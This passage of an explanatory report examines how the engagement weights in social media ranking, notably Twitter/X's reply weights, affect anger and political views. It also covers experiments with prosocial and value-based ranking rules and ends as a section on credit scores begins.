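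The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must explain which criteria matter most and why, and tell users about any options for changing them. Meta also publishes general explanations, including *Facebook Feed AI system* and *Facebook Reels AI system*. Both were updated in June 2026 and contain a warning that the models and their inputs change frequently.

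The law doesn't explicitly require platforms to publish the weights. In 2018 Facebook could have truthfully explained that its feed gave priority to conversations between friends and family, and readers still could not have known that a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes. Facebook has often said that it keeps such details private to avoid helping people manipulate the feed. That is a reasonable concern, but the Spanish parties worked out what the ranking rewarded without ever seeing the table of points. Publishing the results of long experiments would help manipulators much less than publishing the weights, and everyone else would learn more about what the ranking does.

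## Ranking on Twitter and X by predicted replies, likes and reposts

In March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company and four months before it became X, Twitter released much of the code behind its For You feed, including a list of weights. Facebook's equivalent points became public through a leak. Academics have also compared Twitter's ranked feed with a list of posts in time order, without the company's help.

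### The 2023 weights

Twitter's ranking score was a weighted sum of predictions for ten actions the viewer might take. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* goes through the weights in Twitter's public files line by line. The table below applies them to an invented post in which a politician makes a claim the viewer thinks is wrong.

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability | Points |
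|---|---|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Retweet it | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
| Reply and get a reaction from the author | 75 | 0.002 | 0.150 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply to a post | 11 | 0.01 | 0.110 |
| Open the conversation and stay for two minutes | 10 | 0.01 | 0.100 |
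| Watch half of a video | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask to see less, or mute or block the author | −74 | 0.002 | −0.148 |
| Report the post | −369 | 0.0002 | −0.074 |
| Total | | | 0.582 |

The two predictions about replying directly to the post contribute 0.555 points, while likes and retweets together contribute 0.015. A different post that the viewer was certain to like but would do nothing else with would score 0.5, so the politician's post would rank above it.

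Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because people like posts much more often than they reply to them, and with equal weights replies would hardly affect the order. But the exact ratio of 27 likes to a reply was a choice, and Twitter soon changed how heavily it weighted replies. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* describes an earlier version of the same file in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, twice as many as in the table.

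The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* praised two features of the formula. It gave no points for pausing on a post while scrolling, because rewarding pauses would have favoured trashy posts that people can't help staring at. It also gave a large negative weight to feedback such as "not interested", so users could improve their feeds by complaining. However, many people complain about a post by replying to it, and the formula counted those replies in the post's favour.

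### What X publishes now

X has since replaced the model. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the version released in January 2026 uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 model built by Musk's company xAI. X's engineers removed the features they had designed by hand, so the model now learns from people's past behaviour what they are likely to do next. The final score still combines the predicted actions using weights that people choose.

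At first X kept those weights private. Researchers told Engadget that the January release would not help much in understanding how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes a further release in May, which showed the formula but again left out the weights. X published them in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarises the main positive weights, and JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* add details from independent readings of the code. JOPR and Mick both used AI models to read the files, so some of the finer details may be wrong, but JOPR's positive weights match Hutchinson's.

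| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (formerly retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 for some friends' posts |
| Copy the post's link to share it | none listed | 20 |
| Send the post in a private message | none listed | 5 |
| Follow the author | none listed | 4 |
| Say "not interested" | −74, combined with mute and block | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | (combined) | −58.8 |
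| Block the author | (combined) | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

A reply to a stranger's post now counts as much as ten likes, down from 27, and copying a post's link has the largest positive weight. Copying a link may be a better sign of value, since people tend to send friends things they think are worth seeing, but they also send each other things to laugh at.

JOPR points out that the published weights multiply the model's predictions for a particular viewer, not counts of what other people have done. A post with 468 likes and one report can therefore score well for a viewer who is unlikely to report it. Many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes because they divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5).

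X also adjusts the score after adding up the points. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account can't fill the feed. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of theirs. X gives some posts by little-known authors a chance to appear higher than their score would allow, a small version of the exploration that Besbes and colleagues recommend for niche content.

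X keeps changing the weights. In October 2026 Musk announced two changes intended to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. By December, Mick reports, the weight for a like was 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. Any study of the feed therefore reflects the weights and rules X was using that month, and the main studies all predate the August 2026 release.

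### Two feeds for the same person

A ranked feed might contain many angry posts because of the ranking itself or because the user follows angry accounts. To separate these causes, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected two feeds at the same moment for each of 806 American users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The study was published as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

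A browser extension collected the ranked tweets and covered the screen so that participants couldn't see them early. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. For political tweets, participants also said whether the author was hostile to the side the participant opposed.

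Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, which on a bell curve is a shift from the middle to about the 68th percentile. Sadness and anxiety rose by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, both by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. The pattern was similar when Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the tweets in place of the participants.

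The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and one was wrong. They expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tests its rankings partly on whether people come back. But readers reported more of every emotion, including both happiness and anger.

Participants said they didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked for them. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. At least for politics, then, more time on the site didn't mean that users preferred what the ranking showed them. This makes it harder to defend the feed on the grounds that it gives people what they want.

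The study's sample is limited because its participants came from a website where people do small tasks for pay, and about 77% leaned left. They read the tweets as part of a survey, so the study measures reactions to individual tweets and can't show whether those feelings lasted.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the tweets they had already collected, choosing the ones that the person most wanted to see. This tested whether people would still prefer hostile posts after thinking about it. On the whole they didn't, and the third feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility towards political opponents.

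However, it may also have favoured tweets that people already agreed with. A reader who dislikes hostile tweets from the other side can avoid them by asking for fewer tweets from that side, but this also removes the polite ones. Someone who opens X to relax may be glad of this, but the public is probably worse off if people never see the other side's better arguments.

The analysis of the third feed was also exploratory, and the researchers had not registered it in advance. The feed could only rearrange about 20 tweets per person, all of which Twitter's ranking or the person's choice of accounts to follow had already selected. Nobody had yet started writing tweets to rank well in it.

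### Why people reply to what they reject

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at the kinds of engagement that might produce such a gap. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard psychological questionnaire about 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. The researchers scored the posts on the same 19 values and compared the scores with each participant's answers.

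Posts from accounts that users followed tended to reflect the users' own values. But the ranking was more likely to amplify a post into a user's For You feed if it clashed with their values than if it fitted them.

Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* explains this too broadly by saying that people engage more with things they disagree with. The mismatch between people's values and what they engaged with appeared in their replies, which made up just 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

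Replies could matter despite their small share of interactions because they carry more weight than likes. If 6.8 of every 100 interactions are replies and, for simplicity, the rest are likes, then at the 2023 weights the replies earn 91.8 points and the likes 46.6, so about two-thirds of the points come from replies. At the August 2026 weights, 42% would. Nobody outside X knows the weights for autumn 2024, when the study took place, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the effect.

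People probably reply more to posts they reject because X has no public button for disagreement. Someone who agrees can tap "like", but anyone who wants to be seen objecting has to write something. A reply, like a long comment on Facebook, is therefore a poor sign that the person values the post.

The effect was stronger for Democrats, who often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the ranking then showed them more such posts. Epstein told 404 Media that this might be because X carries more right-wing content, or because Democrats and Republicans react differently to posts they dislike, but declined to guess which. The study is observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch.

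Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, directly supported the explanation in response to the study in August 2026. Bier wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait" (posts written to provoke anger) "was the reply predictor" and that X had known angry replies were bringing people more of the same. Bier said that in July X had given predicted replies a 15-fold boost on friends' posts, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

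The published code shows a smaller change. JOPR found that X adds 15 to a reply's usual weight of 5 when the two people follow each other and the post is original, which makes the reply worth four times as much, not 15 times. The idea is sensible in either case, since a reply to a friend is more likely to be part of a conversation, rather than a quarrel, than a reply to a stranger. X has not published the data behind the claimed fall in ragebait, and Bier didn't say how the company measured it.

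In November 2026 X added a more direct remedy, labels for posts that fish for replies. According to the description, predicted replies don't count towards a labelled post's ranking. Mick thinks this is probably in force but couldn't confirm it, because one of the switches isn't in the public code. If it works, writers will no longer gain from ending a post with "agree or disagree?" It may do less about posts that infuriate people without asking them for anything.

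### Switching the ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from the summer of 2023 that tested whether prolonged use of the ranked feed changes people's politics, which neither of the studies above tested. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and randomly assigned them to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. They paid participants to stay on their assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

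About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the ranked feed, X's default. The experiment therefore measured the effect of switching the ranking on for the first group and off for the second.

| Change, in percentage points | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
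| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. "Republican priorities" here means ranking issues such as inflation, immigration and crime highly. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the policy and current-events questions into one index, which guards against picking out chance results. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect is small, but seven weeks is a short time and not everyone kept to their assigned feed.

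In both tests, people's party identification didn't change, and neither did their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The estimates for both outcomes were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

### Why switching off might do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organisations. People exposed to it began to follow conservative political activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so it still includes posts from the activists they began following under the ranking.

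In a large experiment during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The experiment only tested switching the ranking off for people who had already used it for years. If these users respond to ranking as X users do, such a test would find no effect even if the ranking had changed their views earlier. The result may therefore be weaker evidence that ranking has no political effect than many people took it to be.

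New follows are probably only part of the explanation. The share of people following any conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%, while opinion of Zelensky moved by twice as many points, so some people's views must have changed without their following a conservative account. A person who has changed their mind about a war may also keep the new opinion when the feed changes, as people usually do.

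The two columns of the table are also hard to compare because they describe different people. Users on the chronological feed had rejected X's default, and they may be more easily influenced by a ranked feed than everyone else, or less used to one. A cleaner test of persistence would switch the ranking on for one group and then off again for half of it. Still, the group that switched the ranking off was three times as large as the group that switched it on, so a change of seven points would have been hard to miss, and the lack of any reversal isn't just due to too little data.

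### Fitting the three results together

The studies appear to conflict. Milli and colleagues found that the ranked feed made people feel worse about their opponents, while Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation after seven weeks.

The experiments measured different things at different times. A participant who has just read a tweet insulting the other party reports how that tweet made them feel. A participant in the longer experiment gives a general rating of each party, which rests on years of experience and on everything else they read or watched that summer. A feed can easily cause many small irritations without changing that rating. The irritations may also build up over several years, which none of these studies could detect.

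Policy opinions may be easier to shift than party feelings. Few Americans held views about the investigations into Trump as firmly as their views about Republicans, and the feed could influence policy opinions by supplying arguments or making some subjects seem more important. For example, someone can come to consider immigration more important without liking Democrats any less.

It's harder to see how a feed full of posts that clash with people's values could also persuade them. This may partly be because the feed persuades some people and offends others. The effect on opinions about the Trump investigations seemed to be concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters. The same conservative post might strengthen one reader's opinion and draw an angry reply from another, and the ranking would count both reactions as engagement. Average opinion could then move to the right even if many Democrats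 were only annoyed.

Given the longer experiment, the other two probably understate how much the ranking has changed what people see. Both use the accounts a person follows as a guide to what that person deliberately chose. But people find some of those accounts through the ranking, so the chronological feed already contains part of the ranking's influence, and comparing the two feeds on a given day doesn't measure that part.

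### The objective and everything around it

None of the three studies isolates the effect of the weights, because each compares the whole For You feed with a chronological one, and the two differ in several ways. For example, the For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If those posts are angrier than posts from accounts the user does follow, some of the extra anger would appear even with different weights.

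*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2023 tweets to see which accounts gained from the ranking. Right-leaning accounts gained more than others, whichever party the viewer supported. But this advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it.

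Ranking increased the reach of Musk's account the most. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, it appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 and the ranked feeds of 179. Six news organisations, including the New York Times and the Associated Press, were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none were in the top ten in the ranked feeds.

Agitating posts would be expected to gain from a formula that gives so many points for replies. The cause of the gain from Musk's attention is less clear. Ordinary ranking might explain it, since a reply from the most-followed person in the sample would bring engagement to almost anyone, but as the platform's owner he can also have the code changed. News organisations may have declined because plain news reports attract few replies, or because X had a separate reason for showing fewer of them.

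These are correlations. Controlling for agitating posts suggests that the tilt could arise without anyone programming a preference for one party. The political effect still matters, because even if conservative accounts gain reach by posting more agitating material, users see more conservative posts. An earlier study by Twitter staff and academics, covering about two million users, had found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources before Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the only cause.

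The case that the reply weight promotes anger is fairly strong. The 2023 formula rewarded replies heavily, people reply to what they object to, and the company's former head of product blamed the reply predictor. It is less certain that the objective caused the political shift. To find out, X would have to A/B test a single weight and measure users' opinions several months later. It presumably ran a similar test when it raised the weight of replies to friends, but it would have had no commercial reason to ask users for their opinions on Ukraine.

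### Feeds ranked by users' own values

If engagement is a poor guide to what people value, a platform could ask them directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests this on X. Participants choose which values they want their feed to reflect, a language model estimates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the system reorders the posts accordingly.

Suppose a viewer wants more tolerance and less dominance, and gives them weights of 1 and −1. If the politician's post from the start of this section expresses no tolerance and a dominance of 0.6, its score is −0.6, no matter how likely the viewer is to reply. On X, the company sets the weights instead of the viewer.

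Ranking posts by participants' values produced an order that had no correlation with the order in their engagement feeds. The engagement feeds also gave more prominence to individualistic values. This is good evidence that the two objectives differ, but it doesn't establish that people would be happier with the values-based feed after a month, since someone might ask for wisdom and humility and then find the result dull.

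The new objective introduced a distortion of its own by moving posts with a clear moral or personal message above posts without one. As a result, every value became more prominent on average, including ones that people hadn't asked for. A football score expresses hardly any values, so it would tend to rank lower even for a viewer who loves football.

The language model's judgements are another weak point. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) treats the values in a post as partly a matter of perception. One reader may see concern for safety in a post about border controls where another sees hostility to foreigners. A single score for both readers will be wrong for at least one of them, and whoever trains the model has some influence over which one.

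Epstein's group also worries about echo chambers, because a feed that matches a person's values perfectly might never show them a good argument against those values. The stated-preference feed in Milli and colleagues' study may have had a similar problem, favouring tweets that users agreed with. Epstein suspects that many people want variety and serious disagreement, but told 404 Media that there was no data yet to show this. Another approach is to favour posts that people on both sides appreciate. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has tested replacement rankings meant to reduce polarisation.

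Variety is difficult to express as a score for single posts. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* judged their feeds as a whole, asking whether the mix of perspectives was balanced. They also expected to trade some values off against others, such as relevance against trustworthiness. A tenth post on the same side of an argument may be as good as the first nine and still make the feed worse. X already reduces the score of repeated posts by one author for a similar reason. It could do the same for repeated opinions, but someone would have to decide which opinions count as the same.

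## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a test of replacement ranking rules

Only X can change the weights in its ranking, but a browser extension can rearrange a feed before it reaches the screen. This lets researchers test a new objective on a platform's real users without the company's help. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a contest in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), with $60,000 in prizes for ranking rules that might do people or society more good. Stray, Baker and colleagues tested three of the entries and two rules of their own, and report the results in a paper also titled *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026).

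Participants used Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer with the extension installed. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the text of the first posts the platform had chosen, usually about 50, to the researchers' server. The server reordered the posts, removed some or added others, and sent back the new feed. Advertisements stayed where they were. The control group's posts also went through the server, which left them unchanged, so the delay was the same for everyone.

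The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to the control group or one of the five rules. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the presidential election, and just before the inauguration in January. Because some rules started late, participants had used the new feeds for only three or four months by the last survey.

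### Five ways to score a post

Two rules only reordered posts and comments. Both relied on Perspective, a tool for rating online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped fund this part of the experiment. The simpler rule, Uprank Bridging, ranked posts by the average of six Perspective scores:

bridging = (reasoning + personal story + affinity + compassion + respect + curiosity) / 6

Affinity here means mentioning interests or views that the writer shares with someone else. The other rule, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for unpleasant qualities:

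score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (treating people as inferior or as outsiders). Toxicity covers general rudeness, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

Suppose one post tells how a family lost its health insurance and ends by calling the other party's voters monsters. It scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity. A neighbour's polite question about the school budget scores 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on the same measures. Uprank Bridging ranks the family's story first because it has the higher bridging score. The other rule subtracts half of each of the other two scores from the bridging score. This gives the story 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 and the question 0.3 − 0.05 − 0 = 0.25, so the question ranks first.

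The three contest entries could bring in posts from elsewhere:

- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a feed, mainly with posts that the language model GPT-4o judged ideologically surprising. One example in its instructions was Texas producing more solar energy than California. The model also screened out outrage bait and conspiracy theories.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that both parties' supporters would probably like. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, guessed how valuable and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post needed at least 3 from each, so a post with a 5 and a 2 failed and one with two 3s passed.
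- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of a person's daily posts. It matched their topics to what the person had been seeing and drew half of them from politically moderate outlets.

### A small fall in hostility

The researchers measured affective polarisation with two pairs of questions. People rated their warmth towards each party's supporters on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The index combines the two gaps between a person's answers about their own side and about the other.

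Across all five rules, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The thermometer gap fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. In the table, a dagger marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Rule | Polarisation (standard deviations) | User experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
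|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

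The result for polarisation is fairly fragile. The 1.5-degree change isn't significant at the 5% level on its own, and the result for the index is compatible with anything from almost no effect to about twice the estimated effect. The researchers also preregistered ten main outcomes, and with that many it wouldn't be surprising if one looked significant by chance.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post on the results, describes the fall in polarisation under every rule as encouraging. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems because all five comparisons use the same control group. If that group became slightly more hostile by chance, every rule would appear to reduce polarisation.

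Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had significant effects on their own, but the experiment can't show that they work better than the other rules. The second looks more promising because it didn't measurably worsen people's experience. The experience index is based on people's answers about whether they have recently had a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Most of the index's decline came from "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes". Stray and colleagues suggest that news and having one's preconceptions contradicted are often unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued.

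The rules had no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The result for news knowledge is surprising because Add News was designed to increase it. Add News did not do so, but it did reduce polarisation.

### What the thermometer leaves out

Stray and colleagues point out that affective polarisation in the United States has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a 1.5-degree reduction undoes about two and a half years of the increase. That comparison is fair, but the rules still closed less than 4% of the gap between the parties.

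A smaller gap is also not always an improvement, because people can narrow it either by warming to their opponents or by cooling towards their own side. Someone who came to dislike both parties equally would score as completely unpolarised. The Challenge's estimates suggest that both changes occurred in roughly equal amounts, though neither is statistically significant on its own.

Affective polarisation matters mainly because of what it might lead to, such as intolerance or violence. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how strong those links are. Support for violence didn't change in their study, but the small shift in hostility might not have been enough to change it, so their results don't settle the question.

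### Desktop feeds and missing surveys

About 17,100 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 completed the final survey. People completed surveys at about the same rate under every rule as in the control group, and the researchers found no sign that the kinds of people who left differed between groups, so dropout probably didn't create the effect. But dropout did make the participants less typical, and so did recruitment, in which the team approached more than 250,000 people. About 62% of the final sample were Democrats or leaned that way.

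The extension also changed only a small part of what participants saw, because their phones showed the ordinary feeds throughout. They spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on their computers, while just over half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total.

This is one reason Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such a rule for everyone. Another is that people who become less polarised tend to share less polarising posts, so their friends' feeds would improve too. The third is that journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively if that was how to reach people.

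The argument about phones is convincing if the rules work as well on phones. The argument about writers could support either conclusion. After Facebook's 2018 change, political parties learned to write what the formula rewarded, and they would presumably study a new formula just as closely. Under Uprank Bridging, a party could raise the score of any attack by opening with a touching personal story. Subtracting points for insults and outrage makes this harder, but misleading posts that contain neither would lose no points.

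### Comparison with other feed experiments

Academics ran the best-known earlier tests with Meta around the 2020 election. Besides the chronological feed, they tested removing reshared posts on Facebook and cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third. None of these changes had a significant effect on political attitudes.

Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies...*, warn against taking this to show that the ranking does no harm. Iyer, who had worked at Meta on reducing such harms, and Schroeder argue that settled attitudes seldom shift within three months when only one source of information changes, and that changing individual users' feeds can't show what the ranking encourages publishers to produce. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* disputes the chronological test, arguing that Facebook's emergency measures against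 false claims of voter fraud had temporarily cut misinformation in the ordinary feed, which made that feed an unusual baseline.

The Challenge's team thinks its result differed because it tested different rules. A chronological feed removes the platform's ranking without favouring constructive posts, and content from the other side can be just as hostile as content from one's own. This explanation is plausible, but an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is small enough that one good study could easily detect it and another miss it, so the findings may not conflict.

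Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change to the feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They had a language model check political posts on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. In the summer of 2024, they recorded 1,256 people's ordinary use of X for three days. Over the next seven days, they moved hostile posts down the feed for some people, added more for others, and left the feeds of two control groups unchanged.

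People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. These opposite effects are good evidence that the posts were responsible. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were scrolling, and seeing more increased them, but those effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

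Piccardi and colleagues' figure of 2.1 degrees measures warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge's 1.5 degrees measures the gap between feelings towards the two parties. Stray and colleagues compare the two figures despite this difference. The Challenge found no significant change in feelings towards the other party alone. Its participants also had much less exposure to the new ranking, because they used X on a computer for only about three minutes a day, compared with an average of 44 minutes in the earlier experiment.

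Bluesky, a social network, lets anyone build a feed, so researchers could test feeds there without an extension. They gave each of 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: an engagement-based feed like those on the big platforms, a chronological one, or a "diversified" one that reduced the influence of extreme users who post a lot. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

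The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The reason is less clear because descriptions of the feed differ. The university says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear, whereas *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by Kellogg Insight at the university's business school, says the feed made no judgement about content and only made the loudest accounts less prominent. If the second description is right, a platform could reduce hostility without deciding which posts are hostile. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not apply to a more divided network.

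### Whether engagement has to fall

The new rules cut time spent on Facebook by about 7% but raised it on X by about a tenth, and people on X also liked, shared and otherwise engaged with posts more often. The Facebook result is consistent with a feed that already kept people as long as possible, since any change to such a feed could only reduce time spent. X's existing feed was evidently not getting as much use out of these people as it could have. The team says it doesn't know why the platforms differed.

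The increase came from people who were already using X. Among those who had used it for no more than five minutes a week, time on X didn't rise and total time on the three platforms fell. For the whole sample, total time fell by about 11 seconds a day, or 2%, which isn't quite statistically significant. The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", and 2% is small by academic standards, but a platform wouldn't consider it small. Meta's researchers counted a 0.03% rise in visits as a success when they tested the survey question about returning.

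Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people used X, liked posts or reposted them. But people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. Since even that difference wasn't significant, the study was probably too small to detect changes a company would care about. More usefully, they found in an exploratory analysis that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. If that holds generally, a platform could demote hostile posts and keep people's interest in politics.

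Other changes clearly reduce engagement. People given a chronological feed in the Meta experiments spent much less time on the platform, liked the content less and saw more from untrustworthy sources. Together, the experiments suggest that the effect on engagement depends on the rule and the platform, and that some rules may reduce it very little. They don't show that the extra time people spent on X was well spent, and Challenging Stereotypes increased time on X while making people's overall experience worse.

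### Prosocial scores as proxies

Ranking by a prosocial score instead of engagement still means ranking by a proxy, and some of these proxies had obvious faults. Stray and colleagues dropped Perspective's nuance score because it mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had rewarded that score, people would soon have learned to write longer comments. They also dropped Perspective's profanity and flirtation scores, which too often flagged constructive posts.

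Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. GPT-4o-mini may have poorly predicted what Democrats and Republicans would value, since the researchers did not systematically check its predictions. Another possible reason is that posts both sides find acceptable tend to be bland, which would fit the drop in time spent on X.

A score can also measure what it is meant to and still lead to harm. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a University of Warwick working paper, tested an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on the same three platforms. Three of its four authors had also worked on the Challenge. The extension hid anything that Perspective estimated more than 33% of readers would call toxic. Some people in the control group had posts hidden at random instead, to check whether losing posts of any kind had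 an effect.

After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were worse by 0.15 standard deviations among people who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect. The most likely explanation in the data is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. People learn what their friends care about even from angry posts, and the harm was greatest for people whose feeds came mostly from people they knew. People who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics, experienced almost no harm.

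The main analysis included only 664 people, fewer than half of those who enrolled, so the study needs repeating. The Challenge's rule for demoting toxic posts had no effect on well-being, and the estimate was precise enough to make a drop of 0.15 standard deviations very unlikely. The two studies used different questions about mental health, which may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that the Challenge moved toxic posts down instead of hiding them, so people could still find out what their friends were arguing about. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could label toxic posts and let users decide whether to read them, or moderate friends more lightly than influencers.

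Calmer feeds can also mislead people about how angry the country is. In experiments on a simulated platform, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that ranking by engagement made people overestimate how much moral and emotional political content others post. A bridging algorithm showed people less of this content, but they then underestimated how common some of it was.

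Another question is who chooses the goal. Carroll and colleagues worried about recommenders that change people's preferences as a side effect of pursuing engagement, whereas the ranking rules tested here are meant to change how people feel about their opponents. Stray and colleagues recognise that this raises serious ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict more constructive, not eliminate it. Their participants agreed to take part in research, but a platform could make the same change for everyone without asking. Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let Bluesky users choose a prosocial feed or design their own.

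## Credit scores and the US subprime mortgage market

A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, while a company that changes a feed can tell within days whether people click more. Lenders therefore depend much more on their initial prediction, which in the United States is usually a credit score. Mortgage lenders relied increasingly on these scores during the housing boom of the early 2000s, and statistical models built on them badly underestimated how many borrowers would default.

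### What a credit score predicts

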